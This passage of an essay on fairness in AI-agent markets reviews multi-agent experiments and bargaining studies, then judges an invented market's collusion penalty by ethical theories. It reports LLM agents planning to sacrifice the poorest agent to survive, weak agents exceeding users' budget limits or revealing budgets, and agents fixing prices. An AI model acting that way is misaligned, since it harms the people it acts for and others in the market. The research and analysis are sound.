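The last two names come from taxation, where a regressive tax takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. An agent that leaves forfeits its remaining resources, so they can no longer go into the fund.

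Chen's standard example gives the agents 1, 5 and 6 units and sets the threshold at 10. The two richer agents have 11 between them, so they can fill the fund without the third. Suppose that nobody pays anything in the first round:

| Rule | Who goes | Units left | Can the survivors still reach 10? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| All-or-nothing | Nobody | 12 | Yes |
| Random | Any of the three | 11, 7 or 6 | Only if the agent with 1 goes |
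| Vote | Whoever gets the most votes | 11, 7 or 6 | Only if the agent with 1 goes |
| Regressive | The agent with 1 | 11 | Yes |
| Progressive | The agent with 6 | 6 | No |

Under the regressive rule, the poorest agent is eliminated and the two richer agents then contribute the 10 units themselves. They gain nothing by waiting, because they could have contributed the same 10 units in the first round and saved the poorest agent. But contributing first is risky, because if the agent with 5 units contributes all of them while the others hold back, it drops to 0, becomes the poorest and is eliminated instead.

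In this example, all three agents are eliminated under the progressive rule, even though it seems easier on the poorest one. Once the agent with 6 units is gone, the other two cannot reach the threshold, so the game eliminates them at the end.

### What happened when only the rule changed

Chen tested all 19 ways of dividing the 12 units in whole numbers, with every threshold from 1 to 12, for 228 contexts. Seven populations of agents, each built on a different AI model, played every context under every rule, for 33,924 games in all. The agents' instructions stayed the same except for the part that stated the rule.

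The next table gives each population's fatality, the average percentage of a game's three agents that were eliminated. The last column gives the percentage of games under the regressive rule in which a least-resourced agent was eliminated.

| Model | All-or-nothing | Random | Vote | Regressive | Progressive | Poorest eliminated under regressive rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 | 87 |
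| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 | 41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 | 63 |

Changing only the rule moved fatality by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No rule was safest for every population. The progressive rule was the safest for Gemini 3 Pro and the least safe for four of the other six. An operator who chose it after testing Gemini 3 Pro, then switched to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, would see fatality rise from 9 to 58 per cent.

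The regressive rule had the most consistent results. It was never the clear winner for any population in any of the 228 contexts, and it eliminated a least-resourced agent in 30 to 87 per cent of games.

In GPT-4.1 mini's games, the regressive and progressive rules failed differently. When the progressive rule failed, 55 per cent of the agents' first-round reasoning concerned how to avoid being the richest. The fund then fell just short, and the eliminated agent took an average of 3.7 units out of the game. The survivors could cover the shortfall in only 33 per cent of these games, compared with 96 per cent under the regressive rule. The regressive rule therefore did less harm in total, but most of it fell on the poorest. Of the 359 agents it eliminated in the first round, 265 were the poorest of the three, 87 were in the middle and 7 were the richest. The poorest third of agents bore 74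 per cent of these losses, a share ratio of 2.2.

An operator limited to those two rules would have to weigh a lower total loss against a more unequal burden. With GPT-4.1 mini, the all-or-nothing rule avoids this trade-off because no agents were lost under it.

Some agents planned to sacrifice the poorest agent. In a game with resources of 0, 2 and 10 and a threshold of 12, one wrote, "By contributing 0 this round, I ensure A remains the strictly poorest participant". It intended to contribute the full 12 itself later and survive alone. The plan could not have worked because no agent in that game ever had 12. This example is therefore weak evidence of skilful exploitation, although a poorly reasoned plan can still eliminate the poorest agent.

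The two most capable models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, were the only ones that lost agents under the all-or-nothing rule, and they eliminated the poorest most often under the regressive rule. More capable agents may be quicker to see that someone else can bear a loss. Two models are too few to establish this, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that a rule's results on a small model will hold for a larger one.

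### Naming the agent that will lose

Chen then tested whether it matters that agents know whom the rule targets. GPT-5.1 agents played a one-round version in 17 contexts. Some read that the poorest agent would be eliminated if the fund fell short, while for others Chen deleted that information but left the rule unchanged. The regressive rule eliminated a least-resourced agent in 81 per cent of games when the agents knew whom it targeted and 22 per cent when they did not. Without this information, average payments into the fund rose from 29 to 129 per cent of the threshold.

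Hiding the target helped much less over three rounds, where the rate was 65 per cent, compared with 87 per cent when the agents knew the target. Chen explains that agents see who is eliminated and work out the hidden rule. The agents' written reasoning partly supports this, since 65 per cent of the samples taken after a first elimination contained such an inference. But Chen's appendix notes that most of the targeted eliminations happened in the first round, when agents had nothing to infer the rule from. The main reason is probably that agents can put off paying when two more rounds are to come, and the hidden rule then eliminates the poorest. Chen mentions this too, saying that agents lose little by waiting in longer games.

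Hiding the progressive rule also raised fatality over three rounds by 29 percentage points. The richest agent no longer knew that it was the target, so it had less reason to fill the fund. An operator who hides a rule gives up most of the rule's deterrent effect.

The agents' goal made some difference. Their standard instructions were to survive and become the richest, which may have encouraged them to sacrifice one another. Under a cooperative goal, the regressive rule still eliminated an agent with the fewest resources in 68 per cent of three-round games. Removing dramatic language from the rule had almost no effect.

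### How the standard of comparison shapes the verdict

Chen also judges each rule by an "institutional alignment gap", which compares a population with a simulated group of cooperative agents:

gap = population's fatality − cooperative group's fatality.

Chen chooses the cooperative group's play from the rule's equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no agent could do better by changing only its own. The group prioritises survival over resources, so it plays the equilibrium with the most survivors. If several tie, it prefers one that doesn't sacrifice an agent the others could have saved. At every decision, each agent has a 10 per cent chance of contributing a random amount instead.

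This standard makes a large difference to the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| Rule | Gemini 3 Pro's fatality (%) | Cooperative group's fatality (%) | Gap (points) | Excess over Gemini's safest rule (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All-or-nothing | 41 | 47 | −6 | 32 |
| Random | 16 | 79 | −63 | 7 |
| Vote | 18 | 25 | −7 | 9 |
| Regressive | 48 | 4 | +44 | 39 |
| Progressive | 9 | 26 | −16 | 0 |

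(Chen calculated the gaps before rounding, so one differs by a point from the figures beside it.)

The all-or-nothing rule eliminated 41 per cent of agents and the regressive rule 48 per cent. The gap is −6 for the all-or-nothing rule and +44 for the regressive rule because the cooperative group lost 47 per cent of its agents under the first and only 4 per cent under the second. If the standard were no eliminations, which is achievable in every context because the threshold never exceeds the agents' combined resources, the gaps would be 41 and 48. If the standard were the best rule for the same agents, as in the last column, they would be 32 and 39. The regressive rule is only 7 points worse by either of these standards.

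Ranking rules by the gap can also reverse their order by share of agents eliminated. GPT-4.1 mini lost 29 per cent of its agents under the progressive rule and 16 per cent under the regressive one, but the gaps are +3 and +12, so the regressive rule looks worse even though it eliminated fewer agents.

The gap measures whether agents played less safely than the rule allowed, and Chen is clear that it does not measure absolute safety. Dividing the result between the rule and the agents is useful to someone trying to improve the agents, but it does not help agents that have already been lost. An operator choosing a rule for existing agents would find it more useful to know how many agents would be lost, and which ones.

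The cooperative group's figures also don't fit Chen's explanation that random payments caused its losses. Three agents make at most nine payments in three rounds, and the chance that at least one of nine is random is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent. If only random payments caused losses, the group could lose an agent in at most 61 per cent of games, but its reported fatality under the random rule is 79 per cent.

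Its planned play must therefore lose agents in some contexts, which is hard to reconcile with the definition. Under the random rule, everyone can survive in equilibrium if the three agents together pay exactly the threshold in the first round. Anyone who paid less would face a one-in-three risk of elimination, which an agent that puts survival first would not accept. Chen also reports that every gap keeps its sign when there are no random payments. The negative gaps could not stay negative if the planned play lost nobody, because no population can lose fewer than zero agents.

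The simulator's code might explain the discrepancy. Until it does, the claim that the regressive rule is worse than the cooperative standard for all seven populations is less well supported than the raw results. Those results don't depend on the simulated group, and Chen treats them as the main evidence.

Even the raw results come from a deliberately simple game in which elimination is the only loss, so they can't be used to compare a rule that ruins an agent with one that imposes a small loss. Chen says that elimination stands in for consequences such as throttling or shutdown, but agents might respond quite differently to a small fine. The results also describe particular versions of seven models, and Chen warns that newer ones may behave differently. The agents were not acting for people, so the game cannot show how an agent's loss would affect its principal.

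### People with weaker agents

Agentic inequality can arise from unequal access to agents or from differences in their quality and number, according to *Agentic Inequality* (2025). The bargaining experiments mostly test the effects of differences in quality.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over cars, electronics and property. They used real retail prices and also gave the seller's agent an estimated wholesale cost. To measure the effect of unequal agents, they treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as weak ones. They compared 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

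Buyers with a weak agent paid 1 to 2 per cent more than buyers with the strong one. Sellers with a weak agent received 7 to 14 per cent less, or about 9.5 per cent less on average. These averages probably depend heavily on a few expensive properties, since the average price was about $1.4 million when both sides used the strong model.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe this as sellers earning 9.5 per cent less, but the figure refers to the price. The sellers' costs stay the same, so their profit falls by more than 9.5 per cent. Suppose that, without collusion or false flags, each new trader in the invented market spends 28 a week on goods and sells them for 35, which leaves the usual profit of 7. If weaker agents got them prices 9.5 per cent lower, each trader would lose about 3.3 a week and earn about 3.7. This loss is larger than the average of 2 that each lost to false flags under the original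 screen.

The thirty traders would together lose about 100 a week and the 150 buyers would together gain the same amount, so the market's total income would not change. An operator who checked only that total would miss the traders' loss. An operator who checked only the effects of its own governance rules would also miss it, because no rule caused it.

The weakest agents could also disobey their users' budget limits. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices above the limit in 11.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so the users most at risk were those with the least to spend. When users had large budgets, their agents tended to settle early, and some revealed the budget and then paid more than the retail price.

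These were simulations without users, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real people and their belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded without further human involvement.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. This random assignment makes it easier to separate the effect of the model from that of having better goods or being better at spotting bargains.

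People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that the estimated price differences may be too high if Opus also found better opportunities, because the completed deals were not a random sample.

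This is good evidence that a weaker agent can cost its user money, although the participants were volunteers from one company. They exchanged goods only on the terms agreed in a run where every agent was Opus, so nobody had to honour a deal that Haiku had made. The experiment also didn't include a market without agents. Haiku users did worse than they would have with Opus, but they may still have done better than if they had haggled for themselves or not traded at all.

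### Whether people notice

Anthropic concluded that Haiku users did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for those made by Haiku agents.

The average rating on such a scale can be near the middle even if people found every deal unfair. For example, if half the deals score 2 and half score 6, the average is 4. Haiku got worse prices as both buyer and seller, so if one end of the scale meant "unfair to the buyer" and the other "unfair to the seller", its bad deals could have cancelled out in the average. Measuring how far each rating was from 4 would avoid this.

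Participants also ranked the four runs by what they had bought and sold. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run. The difference would have been significant at the 5 per cent level only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference. Many people probably did not notice their losses, since few would know what another agent could have got for their bicycle, so an operator should not rely on complaints to find such losses.

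### Which agents count as weak

The model with the higher general ranking does not always get the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between a buyer and a supplier, using models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew how much demand to expect, but the supplier did not.

Between two OpenAI models, the stronger one did better as both seller and buyer. The seller's average profit was $931 when GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini and $680 when they swapped roles. But when the three companies' best models bargained with one another, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent of the gains from trade as a seller, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 48 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. An assessor who grouped users by whether they had a top model would put Qwen3-Max's users in the advantaged group and miss their losses.

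The companies' older, basic models also made a more serious kind of mistake. In 19 per cent of negotiations, they accepted contracts that lost money for one side, despite instructions to refuse them. The rate was 0.6 per cent for mid-range models and zero for the best ones. Most of the loss-making contracts came from two basic models that could not reason step by step before answering. The third basic model could, and its rate was 2.9 per cent. A simple program that checks each contract for a loss before an agent signs it could protect the users of all three.

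Instructions matter as well as models. Liang and Xu's main factors explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share, and what they told the agents about each side's patience accounted for 90 per cent of that. The factors did not include which company had made the model. In Anthropic's market, however, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

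*Agentic Interactions* (2026) offers stronger evidence that the person giving the instructions matters. People in its experimental market wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, and the results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly. The writers' gender and personality helped to predict how well their agents did, even though the agents had no information about either. Some of these differences were the reverse of those seen when people bargained with each other. Giving everyone the same model would therefore not guarantee equally good deals.

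### When agents help the people without them

A capable agent can profit without making other people worse off. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. In one of the games, players could let an AI agent act for them. Its use raised the gains of players who acted without it by 21.6 per cent, because the agent proposed better trades than people usually did.

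Much of the difference from the price experiments is probably due to the kind of bargaining involved. When two agents haggle over the price of a car, every dollar one side gains comes from the other. In the chip game, a good proposal can leave both traders better off, and a player can always decline a bad one. Everyone in the group also had access to an agent, so the players without one had chosen to act for themselves. The result may not apply to people who cannot afford an agent or don't know how to use one.

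*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), which describes the evidence of losses as "early", mentions two of the remedies researchers have proposed for unequal agents: a baseline service, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar capability. Liang and Xu's results suggest that such credentials would have to be based on bargaining tests, because a general ranking would have matched Qwen3-Max with models that regularly out-bargained it. A baseline service would have to keep pace with the agents other people use, because Haiku 4.5's users got worse prices than people with Opus even though Haiku was good enough to advertise goods, negotiate and close deals.

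## One outcome judged by different ethical theories

Experiments can show who loses under a rule, but people who accept the same figures may still disagree about whether a loss was acceptable. The operator of the invented market and a misflagged newcomer might agree that the screen's mistake cost her 6 that week and that the threat of a penalty stopped most of the colluders. The operator could still consider her loss acceptable for the sake of deterrence, while she considers it an injustice.

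### Why the record does not settle the dispute

The following argument explains why more data would not end this disagreement:

1. A record of outcomes does not determine whose losses count, which baseline to use, or whether anyone deserved a loss.
2. Nobody can call a loss acceptable deterrence or unacceptable harm without taking a position on all three.
3. Those positions come from a normative framework, which is an ethical theory or a set of value judgements about whose losses matter and what can justify them.
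4. The choice of label therefore depends on a normative framework.

The colluders illustrate the first premise. Each of them earns 20 without the rule and 4 with it, but these figures don't determine whether the loss should count in the assessment. Nino, in *A consensual theory of punishment*, mentions an old view, held by Rousseau among others, that offenders automatically leave society and no longer count when people add up its benefits and harms. Anyone who holds that view will leave the colluders' combined loss of 160 out of the assessment.

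The choice of baseline is also unsettled. A colluder loses 16 or 2 depending on which market is used for comparison, much as a rule's score in Chen's game depended on the simulated group she compared it with. Trading records might also be enough to prove that an agent fixed its prices, but not to determine what penalty, if any, price-fixing deserves.

The second premise is easier to doubt because some theories seem to skip one of the three questions, though they answer it implicitly. A utilitarian, who judges a rule by its effect on total welfare, gives no weight to what anyone deserves, and a newcomer who thinks her innocence matters will object to that. Similarly, someone who only compares incomes with and without the rule has chosen the unregulated market as the point of comparison.

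Competition law prohibits price-fixing, but legislators relied on value judgements when they wrote it, and a trader can accept that a law is clear while thinking it unjust. Both points count against a reply an operator might make to the third premise, that the law answers these questions and so nobody needs an ethical theory.

### Adding up everyone's welfare

Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, published in 1789, is a founding text of utilitarianism. Bentham argues that the general object of all laws is to increase the total happiness of the community. He considers every punishment an evil, which lawmakers should allow only if it promises to prevent a greater evil. They should not punish an act that does no harm overall, or use a punishment that cannot prevent harm, causes more harm than it prevents, or could be replaced by a less harmful measure.

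If each unit of income adds the same amount of happiness, a utilitarian prefers the market with the rule, because total income rises from 2,330 to 2,350. The colluders lose 160 and the newcomers lose 30, and both losses count in full, but established traders and buyers together gain 210.

Bentham's requirement to look for a cheaper measure is harder to meet. The better screen described earlier, which misflags 15 per cent of newcomers, would raise their combined income from 150 to 183 a week. If it deterred collusion equally well and added less than 33 a week to running costs, a follower of Bentham would have to reject the original screen.

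The result also depends on who counts as part of the community. Suppose the operator includes only the principals of the 100 agents, perhaps because they pay its fees. Their total income falls from 980 to 850, so a utilitarian who accepted this definition would reject the rule. Leaving out the buyers is hard to defend, since collusion costs them 150 a week, but that is a moral objection and doesn't affect the arithmetic.

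Income is also an imperfect measure of happiness, because an extra unit of income probably adds more happiness for a person who has little money. A utilitarian who believes this should add up something like the square root of each person's income, instead of income itself. How much happiness people get from money is a factual question that researchers can study, separate from the value judgement that some people's happiness matters more than other people's.

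### Giving priority to the worse off

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) describes a theory based on that value judgement, the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." On this view, how much a benefit matters depends on how badly off the person is in absolute terms. Parfit's analogy is that people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. A prioritarian gives extra weight to a newcomer on 5 because 5 is very little, whatever the buyers have.

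Parfit says that the Priority View does not specify how much extra weight to give benefits to worse-off people, so people have to use their judgement. In the market, the verdict depends on that weight. The next table uses income to measure how well off people are and assumes that every member of a group earns the group's average.

| What the assessor compares (invented figures) | Without the rule | With the rule | Better |
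|---|---:|---:|---|
| Sum of incomes, everyone | 2,330 | 2,350 | With |
| Sum of incomes, agents only | 980 | 850 | Without |
| Sum of square roots of income | 757.9 | 760.4 | With |
| Sum of logarithms of income | 551.45 | 551.41 | Without, barely |
| Sum of −1 ÷ income | −28.17 | −28.95 | Without |
| Lowest group income, everyone | 6 | 4 | Without |
| Lowest group income, colluders excluded | 6 | 5 | Without |

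Raising a person's income from 5 to 6 counts for about 1.4 times as much as raising it from 10 to 11 if value is the square root of income, and almost four times as much if value is −1 ÷ income. Two prioritarians who agree on Parfit's principle and on every fact about the market can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

These methods belong to one mathematical family, which Cousins, in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, uses to measure the welfare of a population made up of groups. If *w*(i) is group *i*'s share of the population and *S*(i) its income, the power mean is

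(sum of *w*(i) × *S*(i)^*p*)^(1/*p*).

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. At *p* = ½ it ranks outcomes by the average square root of income, in the limit as *p* approaches zero by the average logarithm, and at *p* = −1 by the average of −1 ÷ income. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest income.

Cousins proves that power means are the only measures that satisfy a short list of axioms. One axiom requires the measure to rise whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. Another requires that evening out incomes without changing their average never lowers the measure, which limits *p* to 1 or less. The axioms do not determine *p* within that range, so a prioritarian still has to choose a value.

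Maximin is the extreme case, in which an assessor prefers whichever outcome is best for the worst-off group. People often associate it with the philosopher John Rawls, who applied a similar idea to the basic institutions of a society. A supporter of maximin rejects the market's rule because the lowest group income falls from 6 to 4. They would still reject it with the colluders excluded, because the newcomers would then be the worst off, and their income falls from 6 to 5. The verdict would be the same even if the buyers' gains were a hundred times larger. Maximin also violates the first of the two axioms above, because a gain for anyone except the worst off leaves the lowest income unchanged.

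Prioritarians who stop short of maximin have to decide whether the colluders count. If they exclude the colluders, the rule raises the sum of −1 ÷ income from −27.67 to −26.45, so they would accept it. To reject it for the newcomers' sake alone, they would have to give more weight to low incomes. The rule still raises the sum of −1 ÷ income², but it lowers the sum of −1 ÷ income³.

The result also depends on the period over which income is measured. Parfit asks whether priority should go to people who are worse off at the time or to those who are worse off in their lives as a whole. A colluder who earns 4 a week this year is currently the poorest person in the market. But if she earned 20 a week last year, she averages 12 over the two years, while a newcomer averages 5.5. With two-year averages for every group, the sum of −1 ÷ income is −27.79 if the operator introduces the rule in the second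 year and −28.17 if it never does. The rule now passes, because the colluders no longer seem poor.

In any one week, ten newcomers earn 1 and twenty earn 7. Using these individual earnings instead of the group average reduces the square-root total under the rule from 760.4 to 756.3, which is lower than the total without the rule. A prioritarian concerned with whole lives could reasonably use the average, but only if the false flags fall at random.

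An assessor could also give extra weight to large losses instead of low incomes. Cousins calls a measure of overall harm "malfare" and shows that minimising it is generally not equivalent to maximising welfare, except when the measure is a plain sum or counts only the worst-off group. Without the rule, 240 people each lose 1 compared with the honest market. With it, the thirty newcomers and ten colluders each lose 2 on average. Squaring the losses before adding them gives 240 without the rule and 160 with it, so the rule passes. Cubing them gives 240 and 320, so it fails. Both methods give equal losses the same weight, whether the trader is poor or rich.

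### What the colluders deserve

The theories so far rank outcomes by how well people fare in them, whereas retributivists first ask what people have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) distinguishes positive retributivism, which treats wrongdoers' desert as a reason to punish them, from negative retributivism, which treats it only as a limit on punishment. A negative retributivist might want penalties for deterrence but would allow them only for the guilty, and only in proportion to what they did.

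Both kinds of retributivist would accept that colluders should lose something, but it is harder to say how much. On one retributivist theory, offenders take an unfair advantage of people who obey the law, and punishment removes it. A colluder's advantage is the 14 a week that collusion adds to her income. Critics of this theory think that crimes deserve punishment because of what they do to victims. Collusion costs the other 240 participants 1 each, or 24 for every colluder. The colluder actually loses 16, which could seem too harsh compared with her gain or too lenient compared with her share of the harm.

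Utilitarians justify proportionate punishment differently. Bentham proposed thirteen rules for matching punishments to offences, including rules against excess (McHugh, 2008, *Utilitarianism, Punishment, and Ideal Proportionality in Penal Law*). He considered punishment an evil, so any suffering beyond what prevention requires would be wasted. A retributivist would object to an excessive penalty even if it prevented a great deal of collusion.

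It is also hard to judge what a principal deserves when her AI agent colludes. If she told the agent to fix prices, she deserves blame. If the agent learned to keep prices high by observing the market, she may have been careless or unaware. A retributivist would need to know which before approving the fine, whereas a utilitarian could approve it if fines make principals supervise their agents better.

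The newcomers did nothing wrong and deserve no loss. Philosophers usually make this point with a case in which an authority knowingly punishes an innocent person, whereas the operator flags the newcomers by mistake. Every system of punishment makes some mistakes, so a retributivist who refused to risk any would have to give up punishment entirely. A more moderate retributivist can demand good evidence before any penalty. The original screen falls far short of that standard, because even if it catches all ten colluders, half of the traders it flags are innocent.

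A flag is much closer to punishment, though the operator could call it only a penalty. The screen takes six-sevenths of a flagged newcomer's income and marks her as a suspected price-fixer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parking ticket as an example of a penalty, since it may discourage bad parking without expressing society's condemnation. An operator could design a small, automatic charge that works the same way.

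### Rights that offenders give up

According to forfeiture theories, punishment is permissible when the wrongdoer has lost the right it would normally violate. A trader ordinarily has a right to keep her earnings, but she loses part of that right by breaking the rules, so the operator does not wrong her by imposing a fine. These theories leave the purpose of the fine open, so they can be combined with a concern for deterrence.

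*Paradox of Punishment* (Goldman 1979) describes the problem this combination creates. According to *Criticism of Combined Views*, Pomona College course notes on his argument, Goldman claims that offenders forfeit only rights equivalent to the ones they violated, which limits how severely the state may punish them. The state must also protect the public, which requires penalties that deter. If only a penalty above that limit deters, the state both must and must not impose it.

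In the market, the paradox depends on how often the screen catches colluders. Suppose the fine may not exceed the harm that a colluder causes, 24 a week. By the earlier calculation, if the screen catches 80 per cent of colluders, a fine between 20 and 24 deters them and stays within the limit. If it catches 20 per cent, the fine must be above 80, more than three times what the colluder has forfeited. The operator can avoid the conflict only if the screen catches more than two-thirds of colluders, because the expected fine can then exceed the 16 they gain. According to Pomona College's *Goldman on combined theories*, Goldman considers a remedy of this kind, increasing the probability of punishment.

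A misflagged newcomer has forfeited nothing, so a fine violates a right she still has. *Innocence Lost* addresses extreme circumstances in which punishing an innocent person might be permissible, and recommends distinguishing rights that a person has forfeited from rights that others infringe. A guilty person no longer has the right not to be punished, whereas an innocent person still has it and the authority overrides it to avert something worse. A weekly overcharge of 1 on each buyer is hardly an emergency, so this reasoning would not excuse the operator for fining the newcomer. Even when an emergency excuses an infringement, the innocent person seems to be owed something afterwards that a guilty person is not.

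The operator might instead argue that newcomers consented to the screen when they accepted the market's terms. A private market can claim consent more plausibly than a state can, since traders can go elsewhere. Nino's theory does not support the operator's argument, because it holds that people consent to a penalty by knowingly committing the offence, and the newcomers committed none. Accepting the terms would also mean little if they did not disclose the error rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection to consent theories, that many offenders do not know what penalty they face.

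### Punishing one trader to deter others

Immanuel Kant argued in his *Metaphysics of Morals* that punishment "can never be inflicted merely as a means to promote some other good". Duindam explains this passage in *How can punishment be justified?* For Kant, a court must find that a person deserves punishment before anyone may consider what use it might have.

Kant's followers can therefore accept penalties on proven colluders, even if those penalties also deter other traders, but they may still object to their size. On Duindam's reading, usefulness cannot justify punishing an offender more or less than he deserves. An operator could not raise the fine for the same conduct from 20 to 80 just because it had started checking less often. It also could not reduce a colluder's fine in return for evidence against other colluders, although competition authorities often make such deals. Kant says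 that if a condemned prisoner offered to undergo dangerous medical experiments in return for being spared, a court would reject the offer with contempt.

Duindam illustrates the danger to innocent people with the example of Cecile, whom a state punishes for a horrendous crime it knows she didn't commit. The punishment calms the public and deters others. An operator would treat a newcomer the same way if it discovered that a flag on the newcomer was false and left it in place to look strict.

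The operator gains nothing from most false flags, however. They weaken the threat of a penalty by making honesty less safe, so the misflagged newcomer is not being used to deter anyone. Kant's requirement that guilt be established first is a better basis for her complaint. A suspicious pattern in trading records is a reason to investigate her, but the operator has penalised her without establishing that she did anything wrong.

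A temporary freeze during an investigation may need a different justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers who doubt free will compare restraining dangerous offenders to quarantining someone with an infectious disease, which can be right even though the patient is not to blame. The comparison suits AI agents fairly well, because few people think a pricing program deserves blame. But an operator who relied on this reasoning would have to end the freeze once the danger had passed, and could hardly justify making a blameless newcomer bear the whole loss.

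Some philosophers combine these theories. H. L. A. Hart separated the reason for having a system of punishment from the questions of whom to punish and how severely. On his view, the good effects of punishment justify the system, but other principles forbid deliberately punishing the innocent or punishing the guilty too harshly. Hart could endorse the operator's aim of deterring collusion and still object to how the operator treats newcomers, at least once the operator knows how often the screen is wrong.

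### What each trader could accept

Contractualists ask whether a rule can be justified to each person separately. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains T. M. Scanlon's version, in which an act is right only if it follows from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Small complaints do not add up, so the 150 buyers who each lose 1 to collusion cannot outweigh one trader with a much larger loss. On this view, an operator should find the strongest individual complaint against each policy and choose the policy for which that complaint is weakest.

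A colluder loses the most, but it would be unreasonable to reject a rule for stopping her from overcharging others. The strength of a newcomer's complaint depends on whether the assessor considers it before or after the screen runs.

Ex post contractualists judge complaints by what happens. A flagged newcomer earns 1 instead of the 6 she would have had without the rule, so her complaint is 5. The strongest complaint an honest participant has against the unregulated market is 1, so the rule fails.

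Ex ante contractualists discount each loss by its probability. Before the screen runs, each newcomer expects 5 on average with the rule and 6 without it. Her complaint against the rule is therefore 1, the same as a buyer's complaint against having no rule. Since she is poorer, her complaint is probably somewhat stronger, so the rule narrowly fails again.

Ex ante contractualists approve of the better screen because newcomers average 6.1 under it, so every honest participant can expect to gain. Ex post contractualists do not, because four or five newcomers will still end the week with 1.

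Johann Frick defends the ex ante version with a case about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Frick would choose it because it is in every child's interest. On the ex post view, the first vaccine is better, because some child will almost certainly die under the second, and death gives a child a stronger complaint than paralysis does. Scanlon first held the ex post view but changed his mind after reading Frick.

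Rüger is not persuaded, and gives an example in which a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either kill the hostage in the one weak box or injure the other 25, leaving each at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If the rescuer can see who is in the weak box, both versions of contractualism require saving her. If the boxes are opaque, any of the 26 could be the victim. Each hostage's expected value is then about 9.62 if the villain kills one and 9.52 if he injures 25, so the ex ante version favours letting him kill one. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should change what the rescuer ought to do.

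Rüger's objection applies directly to the screen. Suppose it always misflags the same four newcomers because of the software they use, but nobody knows which software is responsible. Each of the thirty can expect 6.2, so the ex ante view permits the rule. If an engineer then identifies the four, each of them has a complaint of 5 and the rule becomes impermissible, although the screen hasn't changed. An operator would therefore have a reason not to find out whom it was harming. Frick defends going ahead without identifying the victims when the necessary test is very expensive, but that defence would be weak for an operator that can cheaply run its screen on copies of the traders' agents.

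*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also has difficulty with compensation, because it cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive any. If accepting the risk was in a newcomer's interest, the view seems to leave her no complaint when she later suffers a loss. Yet most people would think the operator should at least refund a newcomer it fined by mistake.

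The next table gives each theory's verdict on the original screen, which misflags ten newcomers a week.

| Theory | The colluders' loss | The misflagged newcomers' loss | Verdict on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Counts in full | Counts in full; needless if a better screen is cheap enough | Approve if everyone counts; reject if only agents do |
| Prioritarian | Counts for more because they are now poor | Counts for more because they are poor | Depends on the weight and the period |
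| Maximin | Decisive, if colluders count | Decisive, if colluders do not count | Reject |
| Desert | Deserved, up to a disputed limit | Undeserved | Reject without better evidence of guilt |
| Forfeiture | Permissible within the rights they gave up | Violates rights they still have | Reject |
| Kantian | Permissible after a finding of guilt | Wrong without such a finding | Reject |
| Contractualist, ex ante | No reasonable complaint | A complaint of 1 against a buyer's 1 | Reject narrowly; approve the better screen |
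| Contractualist, ex post | No reasonable complaint | A complaint of 5 against a buyer's 1 | Reject both screens |

### Three objections

A critic could say that the argument wrongly contrasts deterrence with harm, because a sanction deters by threatening a loss. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham himself divided the harm of punishment into four parts: people who obey the law lose the chance to do what it forbids, offenders fear being caught, those who are caught suffer the penalty, and people connected with them suffer too. A colluder who stops in time to avoid any fine still gives up 14 a week. If the screen is unreliable, honest newcomers also have the fear that Bentham attributed to offenders.

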